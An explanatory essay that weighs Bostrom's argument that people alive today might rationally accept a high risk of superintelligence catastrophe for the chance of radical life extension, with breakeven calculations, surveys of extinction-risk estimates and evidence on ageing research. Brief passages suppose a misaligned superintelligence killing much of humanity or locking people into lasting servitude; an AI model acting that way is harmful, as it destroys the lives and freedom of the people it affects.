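# Would people alive today rationally accept a high risk of AI catastrophe for earlier benefits?

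## What is the gamble, and why do some people think it is worth taking?

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. None exists yet, and some researchers think building one could kill everyone on Earth. It might also cure most diseases and slow or reverse ageing, so people alive when it arrives would risk an early death for the chance of a much longer life. A few writers argue that people alive today should accept this gamble even if the chance of disaster is large, because ageing or disease will otherwise kill all of them, most within a few decades.

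### Roulette and surgery

Critics of fast AI development often compare it to Russian roulette. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has called the current path "playing Russian roulette with humanity", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy titled a 2023 article "Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette". The comparison assumes that people today are like a roulette player who is healthy and can keep a full life by putting the gun down. With one bullet in six chambers, a player who pulls the trigger loses on average a sixth of the years ahead and gains none.

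The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects that assumption. He compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without bypass surgery, the patient might live for several more months, with a small daily risk of a fatal heart attack that adds up over time. Surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death but, if it succeeds, gives the patient many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on the patient's tolerance for risk, how much better life would be after a cure, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available. Bostrom argues that the decision about AI depends on corresponding factors. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds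 it, since about 170,000 people die every day.

The two analogies differ mainly over what happens if nobody takes the risk, and Bostrom is right that doing nothing is not safe. But his own analogy fits badly in other ways. A heart patient consents to the operation, and a failed operation kills one person. Developing superintelligence would be like operating on everyone at once, including people in excellent health and people who had refused.

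### The terms of the calculation

Bostrom treats the arrival of superintelligence as a single event, a launch, though he concedes that real deployment would probably be gradual. Here, "catastrophe" means that AI kills everyone now alive.

Life expectancy here means the average number of years that people in a given position have left, not their life expectancy at birth. The mortality hazard is a person's chance of dying per year at a given moment. If the hazard never changed, life expectancy would be one divided by the hazard, so a 2.5% yearly risk of death would leave 40 years on average. Sixty-two million people die each year in a population of about 8.2 billion, which makes the average hazard roughly 0.75%. A person whose hazard stayed at that level could expect about 130 more years, but real hazards climb steeply with age, so nobody gets that many.

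Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a patient can expect 2 more years of life without an operation and 20 after a successful one, but the operation kills 30% of patients. Operating gives 0.7 × 20 = 14 expected years, against 2 without it. Measured in years alone, the operation is better until the death rate reaches 90%, where 0.1 × 20 = 2. Similar arithmetic, applied to humanity, gives the 97% tolerable risk for which Bostrom's paper is best known.

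Most people value a year in pain less than a year in good health. Health economists account for this with the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, which multiplies each year by a weight for its quality. If the patient considers a year with heart disease half as good as a healthy year, the 2 years without surgery count as 1 QALY, which strengthens the case for surgery.

The result also depends on whose years are counted. On a person-affecting view, as Bostrom uses the term, a choice is good or bad according to its effects on people who already exist, while an impersonal view also includes people who might come to exist. The difference is enormous when extinction is a possible outcome. An impersonal calculation includes every future generation that a catastrophe would prevent, and a few decades' delay looks trivial beside that loss. A person-affecting calculation includes only the eight billion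 people now alive, most of whom would die during a delay of several decades. This view is not selfish, since it can give every living stranger the same weight as oneself, but many philosophers think that leaving out the unborn is a decisive fault.

### Three meanings of "rational"

The claim that it would be rational to accept the gamble can mean that it is best for a particular person, that it is best for present people when their gains and losses are added up, or that somebody may legitimately take it on behalf of them all. One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose three people have 2, 60 and 60 years left to live, and a gamble has an even chance of killing all three and otherwise gives each of them 100 more years. Each can expect 50 years from taking it, so the person with 2 years left gains 48 expected years and the other two lose 10 each. The gamble is best for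 the group in total, because it raises their combined expected years from 122 to 150, but it is bad for two of the three members, who would vote against it.

In his main models, Bostrom considers an average person who has 40 years left to live. He acknowledges that the best time to launch differs between people and that groups have conflicting interests, since those who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than those who are comfortable and secure. However many expected years of life the gamble would add, that doesn't give anyone the authority to impose it, just as good odds don't entitle a surgeon to operate on an unwilling patient.

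### How the argument developed

Bostrom himself did much to establish the opposite priority. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he argued that each year of delay in developing advanced technology and settling space forgoes a vast number of possible happy lives, but that utilitarians should still put safety before speed, because extinction would forfeit all of those lives. He later described the article as showing that, from an impersonal standpoint, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. He also argued in 2003 that utilitarians who count only existing people should accept a modified version of this conclusion, since extinction would deprive those people of the chance of a very long life, but so would a delay that lasted beyond their lifetimes.

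Bostrom put the point more bluntly in *Superintelligence* (2014), where chapter 14 has a section headed "The person-affecting perspective favors speed". People now alive are likely to die within the century, and advanced technology might save them. But he closed the book by naming the reduction of existential risk as the principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on chapter 14, adds that once society has even a modest chance of greatly extending life by some other route, people who hold the person-affecting view should fear extinction again, because they then have much more to lose.

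Economists have approached the problem through growth and health spending. In 2024, Charles Jones modelled a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the tolerable risk depends heavily on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more, and it rises greatly if AI also lowers mortality.

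Between 2023 and 2025, effective altruists and AI safety researchers began debating the conflict between present and future people on internet forums. One case concerns a 55-year-old who can have advanced AI now, with a 50% risk of extinction, or in 70 years, with a 1% risk. Waiting gives this person another 15 to 50 years before death, while launching now gives them an even chance of living for millennia. The gamble may look attractive to someone who is self-interested, but anyone who counts the quadrillions of people who might live later will find it abhorrent. Participants in the same discussion also raised the possibility of outcomes worse than death, such as a world of immense suffering, which could make even a selfish person refuse. Later contributors used the conflict to object to the movement for slowing AI down. They argued that the usual case for delay works only if the value of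 people who do not yet exist far outweighs the harm that delay does to the billions who do.

Bostrom's 2026 working paper gave this side of the debate its first full set of models, which account for safety progress, impatience, quality of life and caution about risk. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom called the paper's focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose writings on the far future are part of the foundation of longtermism, the view that the long-run future deserves great moral weight.

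### What the 2026 paper leaves out

The models exclude future generations. Bostrom leaves the impersonal analysis for later work, and in a note opening the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he says this work "might never get done". The note also warns that anyone who wants to know which timeline is best all things considered would have to consider other important factors.

Bostrom also confines himself to what he calls mundane considerations, the sort that most educated people would recognise and not think outlandish. He calls the "arcane" ones relevant and important but omits them because they would obscure simpler points. These include the hypothesis that we live in a computer simulation, aliens, theology, trade between superintelligences, the moral status of digital minds, and the paradoxes of infinite value. His results therefore depend heavily on these restrictions,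 and a reader who gives much weight to future people or to digital minds cannot adopt them unchanged.

Bostrom also doesn't recommend a policy. Nobody can simply choose when superintelligence arrives, and attempts to influence the date have other effects. A national ban with an exemption for the military could push AI work into secret programmes. A pause during which computer hardware kept improving could end in a sudden and more dangerous jump in AI capability. For such reasons, he writes, the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". For those who insist on a practical upshot, he offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment. This is still a kind of advice, in slight tension with the disclaimer. He is also more confident in the PDF, where he says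 it "becomes clear" that our individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, than in the forum version, where it "becomes plausible".

### How likely is a catastrophe?

A tolerable level of risk means little unless we compare it with the risk people think they face. Estimates of that risk, which people in the field call p(doom), range from nearly 0 to nearly 100%.

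In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 answered a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"; *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) restates the results. For the Forecasting Research Institute's more recent survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of AI experts estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. They made estimates between 19 May and 10 June 2026, both for a world of slow AI progress and for one where, by 2030, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

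Individual researchers have also estimated the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave his estimate in September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reports that the figure is his personal view, not the company's, and that he considers the risk from today's models low. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, endorsed a similar number the same month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a much higher one, though the source is only a newsletter post by gcoleman86, *The OpenAI Whistleblower*. The highest and lowest estimates in the table below come from a list of eleven well-known people in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

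| Who | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow AI progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid AI progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Median 10% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Above 10% |
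| Hinton, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next decade | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Everyone dead, or something close to it | Not stated | 70% |
| Yann LeCun | "Doom", without a common definition | Not stated | Below 0.01% |
| Roman Yampolskiy | "Doom", without a common definition | Not stated | 99.9% |

Few of these figures measure the probability that matters for the gamble, that everyone dies if somebody launches superintelligence. Several cover a wider range of outcomes. Humanity could permanently lose control of its future without anyone being killed, and Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, would not necessarily kill everybody. The expert panel was asked about a catastrophe, which would include extinction, so a consistent panellist must think extinction no more likely than catastrophe. If the panellists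 were consistent, their median estimate of extinction can be no higher than the 10% they gave for catastrophe.

Most of the figures also include the chance that superintelligence never arrives in the period, which lowers them. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence will cause extinction within a decade, and a 50% chance that it will be launched in that decade, they must think a launch would carry a 20% risk of extinction. The panel's rapid-progress forecast is less affected, because it already assumes AI at least as capable as the best humans.

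Estimates of the risk depend as much on who is asked as on the question. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average answer to a similar question was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection, along with changes in the wording and the passage of more than two years. The expert panel's median forecast is five times as high under rapid AI progress as under slow progress (5% rather than 1% for 2050, and 10% rather than 2% for 2100), so much of the disagreement may be about how capable AI will become.

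The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such numbers are not based on data and that their precision makes a wild claim seem authoritative. Hinton partly agrees: "Nobody knows how to estimate it," he said in the interview in which he endorsed 10%, as International Business Times reported. These estimates are judgements that nobody can check against a record of past launches. One can still calculate the risk at which the gamble becomes a bad one without knowing the actual risk, and then see which estimates fall above or below it. Of the eleven people in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, only Yampolskiy is certainly above 97%, though Yudkowsky, at "above 95%", may be too. A threshold of 15% would put six of the eleven above it and two below, and would fall within the ranges given for Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

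## How much risk could raise the life expectancy of people now alive?

Bostrom begins with a model that allows only two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. The breakeven risk is the probability of catastrophe at which the two options are equally good. If only years of life matter, the breakeven risk depends on how long people can expect to live without superintelligence and how long they can expect to live after a successful launch.

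### Forty years and 1,400 years

Bostrom assumes that, without superintelligence, people now alive would live another 40 years on average. He subtracts the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73 years, and rounds the result. This rough estimate is probably a few years too low, because people who have reached 30 have already survived the dangers of childhood and will on average live past 73.

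He supposes that after a successful launch, rejuvenation medicine would permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. Between 0.05% and 0.08% of such people die each year, mostly from external causes rather than disease. A constant yearly rate of 0.07% would give a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or about 1,430 years, which he rounds to 1,400. Rates of 0.05% and 0.08% would give 2,000 and 1,250 years. These are averages, and individual lifespans would vary widely. If 1 person in 1,400 died each year, about 3% of people would die within 40 years and half within 970, while one in ten would live past 3,200.

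Bostrom calls the figure conservative because superintelligence might also prevent many deaths from infections, accidents and suicide, and because he leaves out more radical possibilities, such as uploading minds to computers and keeping backup copies. But the figure is conservative only about how long people would live once medicine had defeated ageing. It also depends on the simple model's assumption that a successful launch would bring such medicine to people now alive, which is much less certain.

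### Calculating the breakeven risk

Let x be the probability that a launch kills everyone at once. People then get no more years with probability x, and 1,400 years with probability 1 − x. Launching raises their life expectancy if

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

Launching gives 1,400(1 − x) expected years of life, where x is the risk of catastrophe. This is more than the 40 years people already have if the chance of success is above 1 in 35, or about 2.9%, so x must be below about 97.1%. Launching gives 700 expected years at a 50% risk, 140 at 90%, 42 at 97%, and 28 at 98%.

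The breakeven risk depends little on how many years people have left now. It would be 96.8% if they had 45 years left, and still 92.9% if ordinary medical progress gave them 100. The length and quality of the life they would gain matter far more.

Bostrom includes both in a general formula. Let m0 be the yearly mortality hazard before launch and m1 the hazard after a successful one, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of life before and after. The 1/m0 years that people can expect now are worth q0/m0 in quality-adjusted years, and their remaining lives after a success are worth q1/m1. Launching is therefore better if (1 − x) · q1/m1 is greater than q0/m0, which rearranges to

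x < 1 − (q0 · m1) / (q1 · m0)

The fraction on the right is the value of the life people can expect now, divided by the value of the life they could expect after a success. With m0 = 0.025, m1 = 0.000714 and equal quality, the fraction is 1/35, so the result is again 97.1%.

Bostrom calculates the breakeven risk for life expectancies of 1,400 and 60 years after launch. The 60-year figure might result if AI improved medicine but didn't affect ageing. The middle column below shows the result of applying his formula to a life expectancy between these two.

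| Quality of life after launch | Success gives 1,400 years | Success gives 100 years | Success gives 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 60.0% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 96.0% | 93.3% |

In the 60-year case, people risk 40 years of life to gain another 20. They need at least a 40/60 chance of success, so they can tolerate a risk of at most one in three. If life after launch is twice as good, those 60 years are worth 120 of today's, and the breakeven risk rises to two in three. Doubling the quality of life always halves the chance of success that people need. In the 1,400-year column, this raises the breakeven risk only from 97.1% to 98.6%, but in the 60-year case it could determine whether people accept the gamble. Even if success added no years, doubling the quality of life would be worth a 50% risk.

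But a doubling in quality of life is a lot to expect from better health alone. On the usual QALY scale, where a year in full health counts as 1, quality can double only for people whose present life scores 0.5 or less. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Those patients value a year in their present state at least eleven-twelfths as much as a healthy one. For people like them, perfect health would raise the breakeven risk in the 60-year case only from 33% to about 39%. Any larger gain would have to come from things that QALYs don't measure, such as wealth or freedom from drudgery.

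The calculation also works in reverse. For a risk of x to break even, people must expect 40/(1 − x) years of life after a success. A 50% risk requires 80 years, and the 70% that Kokotajlo gave requires 133. A 10% risk, close to what Hinton and Hubinger suggest, requires only 44.4. If expected years were all that mattered, a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone would therefore be justified if success gave each person about four and a half more years of life. This is perhaps stranger than the 97%, because it doesn't assume radical life extension. Someone who finds it absurd can accept the arithmetic, but must think that something besides expected years matters.

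### What the 97% does not show

If the risk is below breakeven, launching now is better than never launching, but launching later may be better than either. Suppose the risk is 50% today and a year of safety work would lower it to 40%. Launching today gives 700 expected years. Waiting means a 2.5% chance of dying during the year, followed by a 60% chance of 1,400 years, for about 820 expected years. Waiting is therefore the better choice, even though today's risk is far below the breakeven level of 97%. A risk above breakeven also doesn't mean that people should give up superintelligence for good. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting, he finds that with an initial risk of 99%, never launching is best only if safety does not improve at all.

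Models that consider when to launch can produce much lower figures. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the one-off risk of launching against the background risks humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and added that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. The gap between a few percent and 97% arises partly because Binder considers humanity as a whole instead of the people now alive, and partly because the model allows a later launch instead of assuming a choice between now and never.

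Popular accounts have repeated the 97% figure with varying care. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* correctly describes it as the level of risk up to which superintelligence "increases expected lifespan". In the forum discussion of the paper, a critic took the model to mean that a 97% risk was acceptable. Bostrom replied that saying so would risk being "highly misleading", because the model ignores how the gains and losses are distributed and the possibility that extra years are worth less to people who already have many. His defence of the model is fair, but he is partly responsible for the misreading, because the headings of his two tables call these figures "Acceptable AI-risk".

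The same critic raised a harder problem. Bostrom notes that the probability of catastrophe could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. Suppose a launch is certain to kill 97% of people at random and give each survivor a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Beforehand, everyone has 42 expected years, compared with 40 without a launch. These are the same prospects each person would have under a launch with a 97% risk of extinction, so the simple model favours both launches equally. Most people would find the certain killing of 97% monstrous, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to a 97% risk of extinction, because the survivors could rebuild.

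Bostrom answered that there may be reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing technology to advance, even if the results are the same. He also pointed out that the random killing in the critic's example leaves survivors and victims with very unequal lives, which matters to some egalitarians. Both replies are reasonable, but both appeal to something other than life expectancy. The example doesn't challenge the arithmetic behind the 97% figure, but it makes it hard to believe that a gain in expected years alone justifies a launch.

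### If a misaligned AI leaves survivors

In the simple model, everyone either dies at once or gets a very long life. Bostrom argues that people could tolerate an even higher probability of misalignment than of extinction, "plausibly as high as 100%", because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. For example, if AI were certain to be misaligned but each person had a 10% chance of surviving, the risk of death would be 90%, below the ceiling.

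This works only if the survivors also get their 1,400 years, and an AI whose goals conflict with theirs might have no reason to provide them. Suppose instead that a misaligned AI would kill half of humanity and leave everyone else with an ordinary 40 years. Misalignment would then give people 20 years on average. If a is its probability, launching breaks even when

(1 − a) · 1,400 + a · 20 = 40

which gives a = 98.6%, only slightly more than the original 97.1%. If survivors gain nothing from the launch, the tolerable probability of misalignment reaches 100% only when a misaligned AI would kill nobody.

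### Outcomes worse than death

The possibility of surviving into a life worse than death could also be a reason for more caution. The formula counts death as zero, and Bostrom allows only positive weights for quality of life, so no outcome can be worse than extinction. The forum post *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence* describes this as one of the paper's biggest weaknesses, along with its neglect of how much people care about the survival of the species. The post refers to "s-risks", outcomes that involve suffering on an enormous scale, but suggests that the public may think of them in more familiar terms, such as a permanent victory for their political enemies.

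One commenter on the paper feared that powerful people would align AI with themselves and keep everyone else in inescapable servitude, and thought near-misses at alignment would typically lead to such outcomes. Other readers objected that servitude makes no economic sense once machines are better than humans at everything. The commenter replied that the powerful want to feel dominant, whether or not it is profitable.

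These possibilities may not belong with the "arcane" matters that Bostrom sets aside. He does not list them there, and terrible lives are common enough already. They also follow fairly naturally from his assumptions, since medicine that could keep people healthy for 1,400 years could presumably keep them alive in misery for as long.

To include them, let s be the probability of an outcome worse than death and b the number of quality-adjusted years it takes away. Launching now is better than never launching if

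(1 − x − s) · 1,400 − s · b > 40

If the bad outcome lasts 1,400 years and each year is ten times as bad as an ordinary year is good, then b is 14,000. A 5% chance of this outcome lowers the breakeven risk of extinction from 97% to 42%. If the chance were about 9%, launching would not be worthwhile even with no risk of extinction. If each year were only as bad as an ordinary year is good, a 5% chance would lower the breakeven risk to 87%.

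Nobody knows the right values of s and b, and the factor of ten is only an illustration. But the enormous lifespan that makes the original figure so high does little to keep it high here, because the bad lives would last as long as the good ones. Only the additional probability of such a fate should count against launching, since people could also end up under a lasting tyranny without superintelligence. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause in AI development might itself push the world toward totalitarianism. Without life extension, however, each victim would suffer for at most a few decades before dying.

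## Would advanced AI extend the lives of people now living, and soon enough?

The 97% figure assumes that a successful launch immediately rejuvenates everyone. Somebody would first have to work out how to reverse ageing, show that the treatment was safe, and deliver it to billions of people while they were still alive.

### The case for rapid progress

Bostrom expects superintelligence to find cures for all diseases and to restore old and sick people to youthful health, for example by regrowing neurons destroyed by Alzheimer's disease, but he says little about the steps that would lead to these treatments. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biologist, makes a more detailed case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. They would do nearly everything biologists do, including designing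 experiments and telling robots or people how to run them.

Amodei thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. Many of these discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If AI made such discoveries ten times as fast, the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress would take 5 to 10 years.

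He expects this to eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. Some drugs already increase the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%, and some turtles live for 200 years. He also notes that life expectancy nearly doubled during the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. But as he acknowledges, that increase came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially among children, so it is little evidence that anyone can slow ageing. He said at Davos in January 2025 that doubling the human lifespan in 5 to 10 years was "not at all crazy", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

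A lifespan of 150 is far short of Bostrom's 1,400 years. The usual explanation of how people could get from one to the other is "escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, so they can keep surviving until the next advance. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) argued that a modest success can lead to much larger ones, disagreeing with biologists who expected medicine to add only about 30% to the human lifespan. Amodei thinks most people alive today might reach escape velocity once lifespans are 150 years, but says there is no guarantee that it is biologically possible.

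Bostrom's figure also requires medicine to reverse ageing, because stopping it would leave people with the death rate they already have. Someone whose risk of dying stayed at 1% a year could expect to live another 100 years, but at 5% a year only another 20. Reversing ageing is probably harder than stopping it. Amodei is optimistic about preventing Alzheimer's but warns that the damage it has already done may be very difficult to undo.

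### How long would the trials take?

Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year, because cells and animals grow at their own pace and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. He is more hopeful about speeding up clinical trials, which he thinks are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks about a year per drug is realistic for treatments that work very well.

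Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replies that a better drug is more likely to pass its trial, but the trial won't necessarily be shorter. Researchers still have to recruit patients and wait to see what happens to them. Osteoporosis, which weakens bones, is a good test case because experiments on rats predict unusually well which drugs will work in people. Final-stage trials of osteoporosis drugs succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with 57.8% for drugs in general. But fractures are infrequent, so these trials typically need 10,000 to 16,000 participants, last three to five years, and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

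Teslo calls ageing the most extreme case, because proving that a treatment lowers mortality or prolongs health would require following many people for decades. Researchers could save time by using a biological marker that reliably predicts the eventual benefit, but it took 12 years to get bone density accepted as such a marker for osteoporosis. Amodei also thinks reliable markers of ageing may be the most important thing missing. An OpenAI policy paper gives a median of 8.3 years for the clinical development of innovative drugs, and 12 to 15 years for the whole path from research to approval. The average trial also lengthened from 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 in 2014–2018.

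Teslo is right about treatments that slow ageing slightly, but a treatment as good as the one Bostrom imagines would be much easier to test. Roughly 5% of 80-year-olds die each year, so a group of 500 would normally have about 25 deaths in a year. If a treatment gave them the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, the expected number would be less than one, and the difference would be clear within a year. Finding out whether the treatment caused cancer 15 years later would take longer, and regulators would have to decide whether to wait for that evidence while untreated people died.

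Approval also doesn't give everyone access to a treatment. Amodei argues that people generally use new medicines once they exist, though he accepts that whether infectious disease is eradicated everywhere depends on poverty and inequality. Bostrom argues that AI systems just short of superintelligence would not lower death rates quickly, because new medicines must go through extensive trials and then need more time to reach enough people to affect global mortality. Yet in his model, death rates fall the moment superintelligence is launched. A superintelligence would presumably design much better drugs and trials, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute the drugs, which would take at least several years.

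### What AI and ageing research have achieved so far

AI-designed drugs have reached human trials, but the best-known result comes from a small trial. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. According to BiopharmaTrend (2025), researchers randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 sites in China to a placebo or one of three doses, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than before, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less.

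With about 18 patients in each group, chance could explain much of this difference, and 12 weeks is a short time in a chronic disease. A later-stage trial of another drug for the same illness, nerandomilast, enrolled 1,177 patients in 36 countries and measured the decline in their lung function over 52 weeks (AJMC, 2025). Insilico's own account, *AI Meets IPF*, says that its AI tools have cut the average time from starting a project to choosing a drug for human testing to 13 months, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years. It also says that no drug discovered with AI had yet passed clinical testing. As of 2025, then, AI had shortened an early stage of drug development, but drugs still had to go through clinical testing, the longest stage.

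Attempts to slow ageing have worked best in animals. Silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan, according to the 2025 essay *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*. Other promising approaches include removing senescent cells, which have stopped working properly and send inflammatory signals to their neighbours, and reprogramming adult cells to a younger state. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, co-written by a cancer biologist, doubts that any of these proposals will let people live as long as they like. It argues that the body's systems are so closely connected that inhibiting ageing without serious side effects would be extremely difficult. Even Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century*, a post in favour of treating ageing as a medical condition, concedes that no such therapy is in widespread clinical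 use.

### Is life expectancy reaching a limit?

Life expectancy in rich countries is still rising, but more slowly. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) uses six methods to forecast life expectancy in 23 countries for people born between 1939 and 2000. The highest national life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. The forecasts put the increase at 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, 37–52% slower, and no birth year in the study reaches an average of 100.

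More than half of the slowdown comes from deaths before age five, which are now so rare that preventing them can add little more. Andrade and colleagues also tested most of their methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans they already knew. Some methods were too pessimistic, but generally not by enough to explain the slowdown.

Gains in life expectancy vary by place. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, studied 450 regions of Western Europe between 1992 and 2019. Men's life expectancy rose by about 100 days a year in the 1990s and by 55 in 2018–2019, while the annual gain for women fell from about 72 days to 35. In the tenth of regions where people live longest, men still gained 77 days a year in the 2010s and women 44. The researchers call progress in these regions remarkably stable, but that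 seems too strong for women, whose annual gain had been 60 days in the 1990s.

S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2024 after studying the countries where people live longest. Average life expectancy there rose between 1990 and 2019, but maximum lifespan did not change, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024). The German journal sportärztezeitung reports that the researchers expect at most 15% of women and 5% of men to reach 100, and consider radical life extension unlikely this century unless medicine can substantially slow biological ageing.

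Fight Aging! objects that the results of the old approach of treating one disease at a time are weak evidence of what could happen once researchers treat ageing itself. The objection is fair, and Olshansky's conclusion allows for it. The demographic evidence makes it unlikely that ordinary medicine will soon give people centuries of life, which supports Bostrom's assumption of about 40 remaining years without superintelligence, but it doesn't show whether a superintelligence could slow or reverse ageing.

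### Adding doubt and delay to the formula

The breakeven formula can include these uncertainties. Let L0 be the number of years a person can expect without superintelligence, and let π be the chance that a successful launch leads to life-extending therapies the person could obtain. Let s be the chance of living until they arrive, and G the average number of years they would add. Anyone who survives the launch keeps their L0 years and has a π·s chance of gaining G more. Launching now is therefore better than never launching if

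(1 − x) · (L0 + π·s·G) > L0

which rearranges to

x < 1 − L0 / (L0 + π·s·G)

If π and s are both 1 and G is 1,360, the breakeven risk is Bostrom's 97%. Suppose instead that success has a 50% chance of producing the therapies, and that a person has a 90% chance of living to receive them. The average gain is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 1,360 = 612 years, so the breakeven risk is 1 − 40/652, or about 94%. If the therapies add only 20 years, the average gain is 9 years and the breakeven risk is about 18%.

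In the table below, the 20-year figure comes from Bostrom's case in which medicine improves but people still age. The 75-year figure is roughly what Amodei's doubled lifespan would add. The first row assumes the therapies arrive immediately, and the other rows assume people have a 90% chance of living to receive them.

| Chance that success yields therapies | They add 20 years | They add 75 years | They add 1,360 years |
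|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, at once | 33% | 65% | 97% |
| 50% | 18% | 46% | 94% |
| 10% | 4% | 14% | 75% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 23% |

People would have a 90% chance of surviving a delay of about four years at the 2.5% annual mortality hazard in Bostrom's model, or 14 years at the world's present death rate of 0.75%. Even a long delay makes little difference to the breakeven risk if the eventual gain is large enough. At the 2.5% hazard, 47% of people would survive a 30-year wait for the therapies. If the therapies had an even chance of ever arriving, the breakeven risk would fall from 94% to 89% if they added 1,360 years of life, and from 18% to 11% if they added 20. These figures are averages, and people who are already 80 would gain almost nothing from therapies that took 30 years to arrive.

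Doubt about the therapies also lowers the breakeven risk less than one might expect. Someone who sees only a one in ten chance of gaining 1,360 years still has a breakeven risk of 75%, largely because the possible gain is so big. Suppose a successful launch has a 5% chance of adding 1,360 years, a 45% chance of adding 20, and a 50% chance of adding none. The average gain is 77 years, of which 68 come from the 5% chance. With a 90% chance of surviving the wait, the breakeven risk is 63%, but without that 5% chance it would be only 17%. A sceptic who rejects a 50% risk on biological grounds must therefore be almost certain that people now alive will never live for many centuries.

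Unequal access causes a different problem. If the therapies were certain to exist but only a tenth of people could get them, the average person's breakeven risk would still be 75%. But the other nine-tenths would gain no extra years, so if years are all that matters, no risk of catastrophe would be acceptable to them.

### Living longer without superintelligence

So far, the alternative to launching advanced AI has been an ordinary life of about 40 more years. But ordinary research, or a narrow AI system built for a purpose such as designing drugs, might also find ways to slow ageing. DaystarEld, a commenter on Bostrom's paper, criticised him for treating this possibility as a side case. Bostrom models several rates of safety progress in detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is in the next 20 to 40 years. DaystarEld concluded that the paper takes the viewpoint of a "60+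 year old with cancer and no family" more than that of everyone now alive.

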